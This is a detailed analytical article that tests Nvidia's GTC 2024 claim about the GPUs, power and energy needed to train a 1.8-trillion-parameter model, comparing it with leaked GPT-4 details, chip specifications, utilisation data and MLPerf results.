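# Nvidia's GTC 2024 figures for the hardware needed to train a 1.8-trillion-parameter model

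## What Huang claimed in March 2024

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the keynote at the company's GTC developer conference in San Jose on 18 March 2024. He said that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take about 8,000 GPUs from Hopper, Nvidia's current generation at the time, drawing 15 megawatts for 90 days. With Blackwell, the generation he announced in the keynote, it would take 2,000 GPUs drawing 4 megawatts for the same length of time.

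A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. Here, the word means one Nvidia data-centre chip package. Three generations matter for this claim: Ampere (the A100, 2020), Hopper (the H100, 2022) and Blackwell (the B200 and GB200, 2024). A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. To train the model, developers feed it a huge amount of text, split into word-pieces called tokens, and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. This would take a single GPU centuries, so developers spread the work over thousands.

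Huang's figures contain an absolute claim and a relative one. The absolute claim is that 8,000 Hopper GPUs or 2,000 Blackwell GPUs can train a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in 90 days. The relative claim is that one Blackwell GPU does the work of four Hopper GPUs. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. For instance, if Huang overestimated both chips' speed by the same factor, Blackwell would still be four times as fast as Hopper.

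### The wording on stage

The fullest record of the speech is a transcript that Ernest Chiang published with study notes. In it, Huang said that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT model took "apparently" three to five months "with 25,000 amp". "Amp" is almost certainly a garbled "Ampere", meaning A100 GPUs, since a leaked account of GPT-4 gives the same count. Huang said that with Hopper it would "probably take something like 8,000 GPUs", 15 megawatts and 90 days, and granted that this was still a lot of money. He said that Blackwell would need only 2,000 GPUs and 4 megawatts over the same period.

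*The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024), typed for the technology site AnandTech as Huang spoke, has the same numbers, though with a misplaced decimal point in "18.T" and a missing letter in "15W". It also includes two details that Huang did not say aloud. The model was labelled GPT-MoE-1.8T, and the Blackwell system was the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs so closely that they can work as one large processor. The blog omits Huang's sentence about the A100s, so Chiang's transcript is the only source for that comparison.

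Everything Huang said about Blackwell was a projection. NVIDIA (2024) said in a press release the same day that it expected partners to start selling Blackwell products "later this year", so nobody outside the company could yet have trained a model of this size on them.

Huang explained the comparison by saying that Nvidia's goal is to "continuously drive down the cost and the energy" of computing so that developers can scale up the computation for the next generation of models. Earlier in the speech, he had said that language models were doubling in size about every six months and that their training text was growing at the same rate. Doubling both quadruples the work (derived: 2 × 2), so at that pace a fourfold gain would offset about six months of growth. Huang was arguing for larger training runs, and he did not promise in this passage that the industry's total energy use would fall.

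Huang called cost and energy "directly proportional to each other", but he did not give a price for either training run. A quarter as many GPUs would cost a quarter as much only if a Blackwell GPU cost the same as a Hopper one.

### Where the 1.8 trillion came from

Huang had told the audience earlier that OpenAI's most advanced model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or the details of its training. The number had circulated since the summer of 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) first reported a rumour from George Hotz, founder of the self-driving start-up Comma.ai, that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, and noted that OpenAI had made no statement. Then, on 10 July 2023, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed description, Patel and Wong's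 *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). The details were behind a paywall but were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day.

The leak describes GPT-4 as a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token (a small piece of text) passes through only some of the parameters. It has 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token uses two of them. Every token also uses another 55 billion parameters for attention, the step that relates words to one another. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, later repeated these sizes in openly readable text and gave the total as 1.831 trillion, which matches the sum of the parts (derived: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1,831 billion). The active parameters, those used for a given token, number 277 billion (derived: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion). *Leaked Details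 on GPT-4*, a summary of the leak on a University of Munich site, rounds this to 280 billion.

According to that summary, OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, using around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The summary's total for the training is about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

SemiAnalysis has not been entirely consistent about the number of A100s. In June 2024, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) kept the same total and duration but put the number at about 20,000. Hardware use is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The run would have taken 54 to 60 million GPU-hours with 25,000 A100s, or 43 to 48 million with 20,000 (derived: GPUs × days × 24). Huang's "3 to 5 months" would raise the upper end to about 90 million, assuming 25,000 GPUs and 30-day months.

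The description is best treated as a well-informed leak that OpenAI has never confirmed. Nearly all the detail comes from one research firm. Huang's endorsement adds some credibility, because Nvidia supplies OpenAI and he was in a position to know. But he said "apparently", as if repeating what he had heard, and by March 2024 the leak was eight months old.

### "CEO math"

Huang also said that multiplying such a model's parameters by the tokens gives the number of operations it needs, about "30 40 50 billion quadrillion". He called the next step "CEO math" and used the lowest of the three numbers for it. Thirty billion quadrillion is 30 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

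In Chiang's transcript, Huang mistakenly adds "per second" to this figure, which is the total number of operations in the whole training run. Speed is measured in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) or petaflops (thousands of trillions per second). ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes the sentence without "per second", but still compares Huang's 30 billion petaflops with the couple of petaflops that an H100 can manage, as if both were speeds. Huang's estimate that a GPU running at one petaflop would need 1,000 years is about right, since 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 950 years (derived).

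The leaked figures can be used to check whether a total of 3 × 10²⁵ is reasonable. The standard rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (derived), very close to the leak's own total.

Huang seems to have calculated his figure differently, though he did not show his working. He cited the full 1.8 trillion parameters and only "a few trillion" tokens. With that parameter count, the same rule gives 3.2 × 10²⁵ for three trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10²⁵ for five trillion (both derived), close to his range of 30 to 50 billion quadrillion. If this reconstruction is right, he used about six times too many parameters and roughly a quarter of the tokens, and the two errors largely cancelled.

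The possible totals range from about 2.15 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 2.3. Huang never said which total he used for the 8,000 and 2,000 GPU figures. The choice affects the absolute claim, because a cluster that could do the smaller job in 90 days would need about seven months for the larger one. It does not affect the fourfold ratio, provided he used the same total for both figures.

### The claim in comparable units

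Power, in megawatts, is the rate at which a cluster uses electricity. Energy, in megawatt-hours or gigawatt-hours (GWh), is power multiplied by time. *Nvidia Revs AI Engine*, a newsletter item on the launch, gives Huang's GPU counts and megawatts in one sentence without the 90-day duration needed to calculate how much electricity either run would use. Ninety days is 2,160 hours.

| Quantity | Hopper | Blackwell | Hopper ÷ Blackwell |
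|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs (stated) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Power (stated) | 15 MW | 4 MW | 3.75 |
| GPU-hours (derived: GPUs × 2,160) | 17.28 million | 4.32 million | 4.0 |
| Energy (derived: power × 2,160 hours) | 32.4 GWh | 8.64 GWh | 3.75 |
| Power per GPU (derived: power ÷ GPUs) | 1,875 W | 2,000 W | 0.94 |

Each Blackwell GPU draws slightly more power than each Hopper GPU (last row), so the whole reduction in energy comes from using fewer GPUs. The size of the difference in power per GPU is uncertain because Huang's numbers are round. If "4 megawatts" could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5, the power per Blackwell GPU could be anywhere from 1,750 to 2,250 watts (derived).

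Both per-GPU figures are well above what a chip draws by itself, which for an H100 is 700 watts. The rest goes to processors, network equipment and storage around the GPU, and possibly to cooling. Engineers distinguish IT power, which feeds the computers and the network, from facility power, which adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called PUE. Huang did not say whether his figures were for IT power or facility power. In their June 2024 article, Patel and Nishball put the IT power of a 100,000-GPU H100 cluster at about 150 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per GPU. Huang's Hopper figure is 1.25 times that (derived). Elsewhere in the keynote, he said that a 72-GPU Blackwell rack draws 120 kilowatts. That is 1,667 watts per GPU, and his Blackwell training figure is 1.2 times as high (derived). Facility power at an ordinary PUE would explain both gaps. Network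 and storage equipment outside the rack would also explain the Blackwell gap. Because the two ratios are similar, Huang seems to have counted power in much the same way for both generations.

Huang gave a lower estimate for Blackwell at the Computex trade show in June 2024. According to a transcript by Chiang in *Think in Context*, he said that training GPT-4 on Blackwell would take 3 gigawatt-hours, or 10,000 GPUs running for "10 days or so". That is 2.4 million GPU-hours (derived: 10,000 × 10 × 24), a little over half the GTC number, and about a third of the energy. He also described the model differently, as having 2 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. When discussing how much money GPUs save, he said in the same speech that CEO math "is not accurate but it is correct". The GTC estimate is more cautious, and neither estimate came with enough detail to reproduce it.

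### The separate claim of 25 times

A larger figure from the same day often appears alongside these. NVIDIA opened its press release by saying that organisations could "build and run" trillion-parameter models at up to 25 times less cost and energy than on Hopper. Further down, the company ties the 25 times specifically to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, although "build" suggests training. There it compares a GB200 NVL72 with the same number of H100 GPUs and claims up to 30 times the performance. Huang's training figures imply 3.75 times less energy, so applying the 25 to training overstates his claim almost sevenfold.

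Even for inference, the speed-up depends heavily on the set-up. In their April 2024 analysis, Patel and Nishball called the 30-fold figure a very specific best case. One reason was that Nvidia had run Blackwell in a 4-bit number format, FP4, and the older chips in an 8-bit one, FP8. Using fewer bits per number allows more operations per second but reduces precision. Without the FP4 advantage, the gain in Patel and Nishball's simulations was about 18 times, and it fell below 8 with short prompts and longer answers.

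Neither the press release nor NVIDIA's *GTC Wrap-Up* (2024), the company's summary of the keynote, compares 8,000 GPUs with 2,000. The *GTC Wrap-Up* credits Blackwell with 2.5 times Hopper's FP8 training performance per chip, a figure Huang also gave on stage some minutes before the training passage. That figure does not account for his fourfold reduction in GPUs. If each Blackwell GPU did the work of 2.5 Hopper GPUs, the 90-day run would need 3,200 Blackwell GPUs (derived: 8,000 ÷ 2.5) rather than the 2,000 Huang stated.

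## Checking the figures against chip specifications

One way to judge the gap between 3,200 Blackwell GPUs and 2,000 is to compare the speed each chip must reach in Huang's two scenarios with its peak speed. No GPU runs at its peak throughout training, because the chips wait for data from one another and the run stops when hardware fails. Engineers call the share of peak speed that goes into useful training work model FLOP utilisation (MFU). *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an MFU of 17% to 55% for the notable models in the group's database, and about 34% for GPT-4.

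### The speed each GPU must sustain

The required speed per GPU is the total training compute divided by the number of GPUs and by the number of seconds in 90 days (7.776 million). The total can be either Huang's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or SemiAnalysis's 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. BF16, a 16-bit format, is the conservative choice for training, and FP8 doubles its peak. Nvidia's headline figures are twice these peaks because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and that large training runs do not normally use. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for BF16, and the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of its computing cluster, gives the value without sparsity as half that. For the GB200 without sparsity, Patel and Nishball give 2,500 TFLOPS in BF16, and Epoch AI gives 360 petaflops in FP8 for a 72-GPU rack,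 or 5,000 TFLOPS per GPU (360,000 ÷ 72).

| Derived | Total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Speed needed per Hopper GPU | 346 TFLOPS | 482 TFLOPS |
| Share of Hopper's BF16 peak (989) | 35% | 49% |
| Share of Hopper's FP8 peak (1,979) | 17% | 24% |
| Speed needed per Blackwell GPU | 1,382 TFLOPS | 1,929 TFLOPS |
| Share of Blackwell's BF16 peak (2,500) | 55% | 77% |
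| Share of Blackwell's FP8 peak (5,000) | 28% | 39% |

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that AI labs were reaching up to 40% utilisation in 16-bit formats and 35% in FP8 when training trillion-parameter models on H100s. By that standard, Huang's Hopper figure is realistic in BF16 with the smaller total and ambitious with the larger one, but it would be easy to reach in FP8 with either total.

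The Blackwell figure is much harder to reach in BF16. The larger total would require 77% utilisation, far above anything in Epoch AI's database, and the smaller one would require 55%, the top of the range. FP8 would require 28% to 39%, which is close to what labs had already managed on Hopper. Huang did not name a format for either generation, but the Hopper figure is plausible in both formats, and the Blackwell figure is plausible if the chips train in FP8.

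### A fourfold gain from a chip 2.5 times as fast

Blackwell's peak is 2.53 times Hopper's in both BF16 (2,500 ÷ 989) and FP8 (5,000 ÷ 1,979), which is where Nvidia's figure of 2.5 times per chip comes from. A fourfold gain per chip would require another factor of about 1.6 (4 ÷ 2.53). Faster links between chips could account for it, as could using a lower-precision format on Blackwell only.

The links matter because a model this large does not fit on one GPU. Patel and Nishball's June 2024 article puts the memory needed for the parameters and the optimiser state (records the training algorithm keeps for each parameter) at up to 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so at that upper figure a single copy of the model would need at least 135 GPUs (10,800 ÷ 80), or 17 eight-GPU servers (135 ÷ 8, rounded up). A GB200 NVL72 rack has 13.4 terabytes, according to NVIDIA's product page, so one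 rack could hold the whole copy, though training also needs memory for intermediate results.

GPUs that share a copy of the model constantly exchange results. In an H100 cluster, only the eight GPUs inside a server can do this over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection. Traffic between servers uses a conventional network. Patel and Nishball's April 2024 analysis gives that network's speed as 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 900 between the GPUs of an NVL72 rack, which is 18 times as fast (derived). Nvidia gives the figure as 36 times in its technical documentation, apparently by counting both directions for NVLink and one for Ethernet. A mixture-of-experts model benefits more from the faster connection than most designs, since each token must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts.

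Faster links raise utilisation by cutting the time that GPUs spend waiting, but they do not raise a chip's peak speed. If both generations used the same number format, utilisation on Blackwell would have to be about 1.6 times that on Hopper. In BF16, this means a rise from 35% to 55%, or from 49% to an implausible 77%. In FP8, Blackwell's utilisation would be unremarkable, but Hopper's would be only 17% to 24%, well below the 35% that labs were reaching. Faster links can therefore explain the whole gap only if utilisation is exceptionally high on Blackwell or unusually low on Hopper.

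A switch from BF16 on Hopper to FP8 on Blackwell more easily explains the fourfold difference. Blackwell's FP8 peak is 5.06 times Hopper's BF16 peak (derived: 5,000 ÷ 989). Some of that gain is lost in practice, because halving the number of bits speeds up the arithmetic more than everything else. With the utilisation that Patel and Nishball reported for H100s in June 2024, 35% in FP8 and 40% in 16-bit, the gain would be 4.4 times (derived: 5.06 × 35 ÷ 40). Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, found a wider gap in tests on 128 H100s with Nvidia's software from December 2024. Utilisation was 39.5% in FP8 and 54% in BF16, which would make the gain 3.7 times (derived: 5.06 × 39.5 ÷ 54). Both estimates are close to four without including any gain from the links.

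NVIDIA has offered both explanations. Its documentation credits the size and speed of the NVLink network with speeding up the training of GPT-MoE-1.8T by up to four times. The product page credits a faster engine for FP8 calculations, complemented by NVLink. A post on NVIDIA's developer site mentions both FP8 and lower communication overhead. Neither the product page nor the post states which format the H100s used.

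A claim about a smaller Blackwell system gives a rough idea of how much the rack contributes. *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, a page from Exxact, which sells the hardware, says the DGX B200 has three times the training performance of its Hopper predecessor. The DGX B200 has eight GPUs, like an H100 server, each with a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOPS, 2.28 times Hopper's (derived). The GB200's fourfold figure is a third higher. Its higher peak accounts for 11% (derived: 2,500 ÷ 2,250), which leaves about 20% for the 72-GPU network and any other differences between the systems. If the threefold and fourfold figures are on the same basis, the larger network explains only part of the gain beyond peak speed, because even the eight-GPU system exceeds the ratio of peak speeds by about 30% (derived: 3 ÷ 2.28).

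### Nvidia's projection for 32,768 GPUs

The fourfold figure also appears in Nvidia's written marketing, with slightly more detail than Huang gave on stage. On its product page, Nvidia claims "4x faster training for large language models at scale". A footnote specifies a 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and compares 4,096 HGX H100 systems with 456 GB200 NVL72 racks. An HGX H100 has eight GPUs and an NVL72 rack has 72, so the two sides have almost the same number of GPUs, with 32,768 Hopper (4,096 × 8) and 32,832 Blackwell (456 × 72). The Blackwell datasheet (NVIDIA, 2026) includes the same comparison under a chart labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T Model Training Speedup" and, two years after the keynote, still carries the warning "Projected performance, subject to change".

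Huang's claim is slightly different, because he kept the training time fixed and reduced the number of GPUs, whereas the footnote keeps the number of GPUs fixed and reduces the time. The two are equivalent only if doubling the size of a cluster doubles its speed. That is rarely exactly true, because larger clusters spend more time on communication and recovery from failures.

The projected cluster is also much larger, with 16 times as many GPUs as Huang's Blackwell cluster and four times as many as his Hopper cluster (derived). Fast links are likely to help most where communication takes up the most time, so a gain projected for 32,768 GPUs could be smaller at a few thousand. But Huang's Blackwell cluster is a quarter the size of the Hopper cluster it replaces, so it should be easier to keep busy, which would increase the gain. NVIDIA has not published enough detail to show which effect is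 larger.

### Whether 90 days understates Hopper

A fourfold gain can come from a slow baseline as well as from a fast new chip. SemiAnalysis has twice estimated how long GPT-4 would take to train on H100s, and both estimates are well below Huang's. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that 100,000 H100s could do it in four days in FP8. With the same total GPU time, 8,000 H100s would take 50 days (derived: 100,000 × 4 ÷ 8,000).

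The other estimate comes from text leaked in 2023, which Thompson (2023) reproduces in *GPT-4*. The estimate is about 8,192 H100s for about 55 days, equivalent to 56 days on 8,000 (derived). The text does not specify a number format, but each GPU would have to sustain 552 TFLOPS, which is 56% of the BF16 peak or 28% of the FP8 peak (derived from 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP). FP8 is the more likely assumption. Both estimates come from the same firm, so they are not independent.

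Utilisation figures are another way to check. In their 2025 tests, Patel and Nishball trained a copy of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Utilisation in BF16 rose from 34% with the January 2024 version to 54% with the December version, on the same type of chip. The table applies both these figures and those for trillion-parameter runs to Huang's 8,000 GPUs.

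| Utilisation on 8,000 H100s | Days for 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP (derived) | Days for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 34% (GPT-3 test, January 2024 software) | 93 | 129 |
| BF16, 40% (trillion-parameter runs, June 2024) | 79 | 110 |
| BF16, 54% (GPT-3 test, December 2024 software) | 58 | 81 |
| FP8, 35% (trillion-parameter runs, June 2024) | 45 | 63 |

Huang's 90 days was a fair estimate for BF16 training when he spoke. It is very close to the first row's result for the smaller total and falls between the two results in the second row. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B also supports it. Patel and Nishball note that Meta reached 41% in BF16 on 16,000 H100s, which would mean 77 days for the smaller total (derived). The 54% result is probably too optimistic for this job because it comes from 128 GPUs training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token and so avoids the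 extra traffic between experts.

Ninety days is slow for Hopper, however, if the training uses FP8. H100s also support FP8, so a developer willing to use it on Blackwell could have considered it on Hopper. On SemiAnalysis's two estimates, finishing in 90 days would take about 4,400 to 5,000 H100s rather than 8,000 (derived from 8,000 × 50 ÷ 90 and 8,192 × 55 ÷ 90). Each of Huang's 2,000 Blackwell GPUs would then replace 2.2 to 2.5 Hopper GPUs, which is roughly the ratio of the chips' peak speeds.

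This result assumes Huang sized his clusters for the smaller total. If he used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same H100 speeds would require 6,200 to 7,000 GPUs, and each Blackwell GPU would replace 3.1 to 3.5 of them (derived). Either way, part of the fourfold gain seems to come from the choice of baseline. A customer moving from BF16 on Hopper to FP8 on Blackwell could see close to a fourfold gain, while one already using FP8 on Hopper should expect less.

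### The power figures

Patel and Nishball's June 2024 article breaks down the power use of an H100 cluster. Each GPU draws 700 watts, and the processors, network cards and power supplies in its server add about 575 watts per GPU. Storage, switches and other equipment in the cluster add roughly 10%, which works out to about 1,400 watts per GPU (1,275 × 1.1), or 11.2 megawatts for 8,000 GPUs, before cooling.

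The same article says 100,000 H100s would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year. This is an average of 182 megawatts over 8,760 hours, or 14.5 megawatts for 8,000 GPUs (derived). This average is well above the article's figure for IT power, so it presumably includes cooling and electrical losses. Huang's 15 megawatts is close to the 14.5 megawatts, so it makes sense as the power of the whole facility.

His 4 megawatts for Blackwell is harder to match. At the 120 kilowatts per rack that he quoted, 2,000 GPUs draw 3.3 megawatts (derived: 2,000 ÷ 72 × 120 kW). Epoch AI uses a higher figure of 196 kilowatts per rack. It starts from the 132 kilowatts published by the server maker HPE, adds 10% for other IT equipment, and multiplies by a PUE of 1.35. From this it estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. The table applies the same 10% addition and PUE to all three starting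 points.

| Derived | Hopper | Blackwell, 120 kW rack | Blackwell, 132 kW rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or rack power per GPU | 1,275 W | 1,667 W | 1,833 W |
| With 10% for other IT equipment | 1,403 W | 1,833 W | 2,017 W |
| With a PUE of 1.35 | 1,893 W | 2,475 W | 2,723 W |
| Facility power for Huang's cluster | 15.1 MW | 5.0 MW | 5.4 MW |
| Huang's figure | 15 MW | 4 MW | 4 MW |

With these allowances, the Hopper cluster's power almost exactly matches Huang's figure, and the Blackwell cluster's is 24% to 36% above his. The reduction in energy would be about threefold rather than 3.75-fold (derived: 15.1 ÷ 5.0 = 3.0 and 15.1 ÷ 5.4 = 2.8). Even with the 120-kilowatt rack, Huang's 4 megawatts leaves only about 9% for cooling and losses once the other IT equipment is included, compared with 34% in his Hopper figure (derived). Some difference is reasonable because the NVL72 is liquid-cooled,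 while most H100 servers use air, which takes more energy to move. He may also have left some of the facility's power out of the Blackwell figure.

The chips improved much less than this. Patel and Nishball calculated in April 2024 that a GB200 delivers only 47% more BF16 speed per watt of GPU power than an H100. It is 2.53 times as fast, but each GPU draws 1,200 watts instead of 700, or 1.71 times as much (derived: 2.53 ÷ 1.71 = 1.48).

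The 47% and the 3.75-fold energy saving are compatible because they measure different things. Huang's training speed rises fourfold per GPU rather than 2.53-fold, which includes the effect of better links or the lower-precision format. His power figures also cover the whole system, and they rise only 7% per GPU, from 1,875 to 2,000 watts. Without the chip, the system's power falls from 1,175 watts per GPU on Hopper to 800 on Blackwell (derived). The extra training speed and the smaller overhead each contribute a factor of about 1.6, which together raise the gain from about 1.5-fold to 3.75-fold (derived: 1.48 × 1.58 × 1.61).

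The energy claim therefore depends on more assumptions than the GPU count does. If Blackwell trained only 2.5 times as fast as Hopper, Huang's power figures would mean it cut energy use by a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI's higher power allowance for Blackwell would lower that factor to about 1.7 (both factors are derived).

### The same claim for Rubin

Nvidia made a similar claim for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, at the CES trade show in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train mixture-of-experts models. Nvidia's product page bases this on a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month, and again labels it a projection. The page gives no power figure for the comparison, but says elsewhere that a 100-megawatt facility holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs,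 which works out to 2,500 watts each.

The number format matters even more here. Rubin's peak speed is 1.6 times that of the GB200 in BF16, but 3.5 times in both FP8 and NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format (calculated from the two product pages, without sparsity). Nvidia makes a separate fourfold claim for the eight-GPU version of Rubin, which its datasheet bases on a fourfold increase in NVFP4 training speed, more memory and faster links. A developer who stays with BF16 has little reason to expect a fourfold gain.

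## What benchmark tests measured

The main public measurements of training speed come from MLPerf Training, a set of tests published by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each test has a set model, dataset and quality target, and the score is the time a system takes to reach that target. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the times for peer review. Version 6.0, the June 2026 round, had 24 submitters and 95 different systems, according to MLCommons (2026).

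The Llama results below come from the "closed" division, where entrants must use prescribed training settings. The rule matters because settings can affect training time more than hardware does. In the "open" division, the server maker HPE cut the time for one test on a single 72-GPU rack from 475 minutes to 50 by changing only the warm-up period and the batch size, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of submitters' statements.

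### Llama 3.1 405B on both generations

The most useful of these tests for assessing Huang's claim is pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's dense model, because Nvidia has entered Hopper and Blackwell with the same number of GPUs. In version 5.0 (June 2025), Nvidia reported 269 minutes for 512 Hopper GPUs and 121 minutes for 512 GB200s, both in FP8. In version 5.1 (November 2025), it switched Blackwell to 4-bit NVFP4, keeping the last few training steps in FP8 to protect accuracy. It then compared the new Blackwell times with the Hopper time from June.

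| 512 GPUs on each side | Hopper | Blackwell | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, version 5.0 | FP8, 269 min | FP8, 121 min | 2.2 |
| GB200, version 5.1 | FP8, 269 min (version 5.0) | NVFP4, 84 min (derived) | 3.2 |
| GB300, version 5.1 | FP8, 269 min (version 5.0) | NVFP4, 64 min (derived) | 4.2 |

When both chips used the same number format, Blackwell's measured speedup over Hopper was a little below its 2.5-fold advantage in peak speed. FP4 doubles Blackwell's peak speed to about five times Hopper's in FP8 (derived), but it raised the measured speed only 1.4-fold, and that gain includes five months of software improvements. Only the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell with more memory and faster FP4 arithmetic, was more than four times as fast as Hopper, whereas Huang's claim was about the GB200.

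Blackwell GPUs were also faster in a larger cluster. In version 5.1, 2,560 of them finished in 18.8 minutes, three times as fast as Nvidia's earlier entry with the same number of Hopper GPUs.

In the version 5.0 results, Nvidia reported up to 1,960 TFLOPS on the GB200, slightly more than the 1,929 that each of Huang's 2,000 GPUs would need to complete his larger total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. At that speed, 2,000 Blackwell GPUs could finish the run in 89 days (derived) in FP8, if a mixture-of-experts model ran as efficiently as the dense model tested. But at Hopper's speed on the same test, the run would need only about 4,400 Hopper GPUs rather than 8,000 (derived: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 1,960 ÷ 2.22 TFLOPS).

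Nvidia's more recent headline comparisons no longer use Hopper as the baseline. For version 6.0, Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. Multiplying this by the GB200's 3.2-times speedup over Hopper would give about five times Hopper's speed. However, the 1.6 figure is a best case, and in the previous round the GB300 was 1.3 times as fast as the GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B (derived: 4.2 ÷ 3.2). In November 2026, Nvidia reported that Rubin was up to twice as fast as the GB300 in version 6.1.

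### Huang's clusters at the measured speed-up

If each Blackwell GPU does the work of 3.2 Hopper GPUs, 2,500 Blackwell GPUs could replace 8,000 Hopper GPUs. Huang's figures imply 2,000 watts per GPU. At that rate, the 2,500 GPUs would draw 5 megawatts and use 10.8 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, 25% more than his 4 megawatts and 8.64 gigawatt-hours.

| Speed-up per GPU | Blackwell GPUs (derived) | Power (derived) | Energy in 90 days (derived) | Energy saving over Hopper's 32.4 GWh (derived) |
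|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (FP8 on both) | 3,636 | 7.3 MW | 15.7 GWh | 2.1 times |
| 3.0 (2,560 GPUs) | 2,667 | 5.3 MW | 11.5 GWh | 2.8 times |
| 3.2 (FP4 against FP8) | 2,500 | 5.0 MW | 10.8 GWh | 3.0 times |
| 4.0 (Huang) | 2,000 | 4.0 MW | 8.64 GWh | 3.75 times |

The GPU count, power and energy are all inversely proportional to the speed-up. The energy is 34.56 GWh divided by the speed-up (derived from 8,000 GPUs × 2,000 W × 2,160 hours).

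None of the measured rows covers a switch from BF16 on Hopper to FP8 on Blackwell, the most likely explanation for Huang's factor of four. The August 2025 tests by Patel and Nishball allow a rough estimate. On Llama 3 405B, their H100s reached about 43% utilisation in FP8 and 54% in BF16, so FP8 was about 1.6 times as fast (derived: 0.43 × 1,979 ÷ (0.54 × 989)). Multiplying this by the 2.2-fold gain in FP8 gives a 3.5-fold speedup, or about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs (derived). For a dense model, that is fairly close to Huang's claim.

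### Energy use on H100s

Patel and Nishball used Nvidia's own benchmarking scripts on Nvidia's internal H100 cluster, so their results show what well-tuned hardware can do. BF16 utilisation on GPT-3 rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, which they attribute to software changes, including faster arithmetic routines and better communication code. They estimate that training speed increased by 57%. If Huang's model had benefited equally, a job that needed 8,000 H100s in January 2024 would have needed about 5,100 by December (derived: 8,000 ÷ 1.57).

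They also estimated that training Llama 3 405B in BF16 used 8.8 joules per token, including the processors, network, storage and cooling. By the rule of six operations per parameter, each token takes 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP (derived: 6 × 405 billion), so each operation uses about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² joules (derived: 8.8 ÷ 2.43 × 10¹²). At that rate, the leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 22 gigawatt-hours and Huang's 3 × 10²⁵ would take 30 (derived, with 3.6 × 10¹² joules to the gigawatt-hour). Huang's figure of 32.4 gigawatt-hours for Hopper is close to the higher of these.

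Training in FP8 would use much less energy. Training GPT-3 in FP8 with the December 2024 software took 2.46 joules per token. At the same energy per FLOP, the same two totals would take 14 to 20 gigawatt-hours (derived: 2.46 ÷ (6 × 175 billion) joules per FLOP), which is only 1.6 to 2.3 times Huang's Blackwell figure of 8.64 gigawatt-hours (derived).

Patel and Nishball estimated the cluster's power draw rather than metering it. At 54% utilisation, their energy figure implies about 1,930 watts per GPU (derived), close to Huang's 1,875. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their firm's power estimates already matched his in the comparison of specifications.

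Measurements of power under load are scarcer. Krai, a benchmarking company, reported in MLCommons' collection that the H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory, drew about 700 watts, the H100's rated maximum, while fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model. The GH200, which pairs a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia processor, drew about 510 watts and took 30% to 35% longer.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) models the power draw of whole eight-GPU H100 servers. Its model, fitted to measured power, predicted the draw during training with an average error of 11.5%, while estimates from rated power were off by 27% to 37%. If Huang's 15 megawatts came from rated power, an error of that size would be 4 to 5.5 megawatts (derived), as much as his entire Blackwell cluster would draw. The Blackwell power figures used here are also ratings or Huang's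 own numbers, so they could be wrong by a similar proportion.

### Tests on mixture-of-experts models

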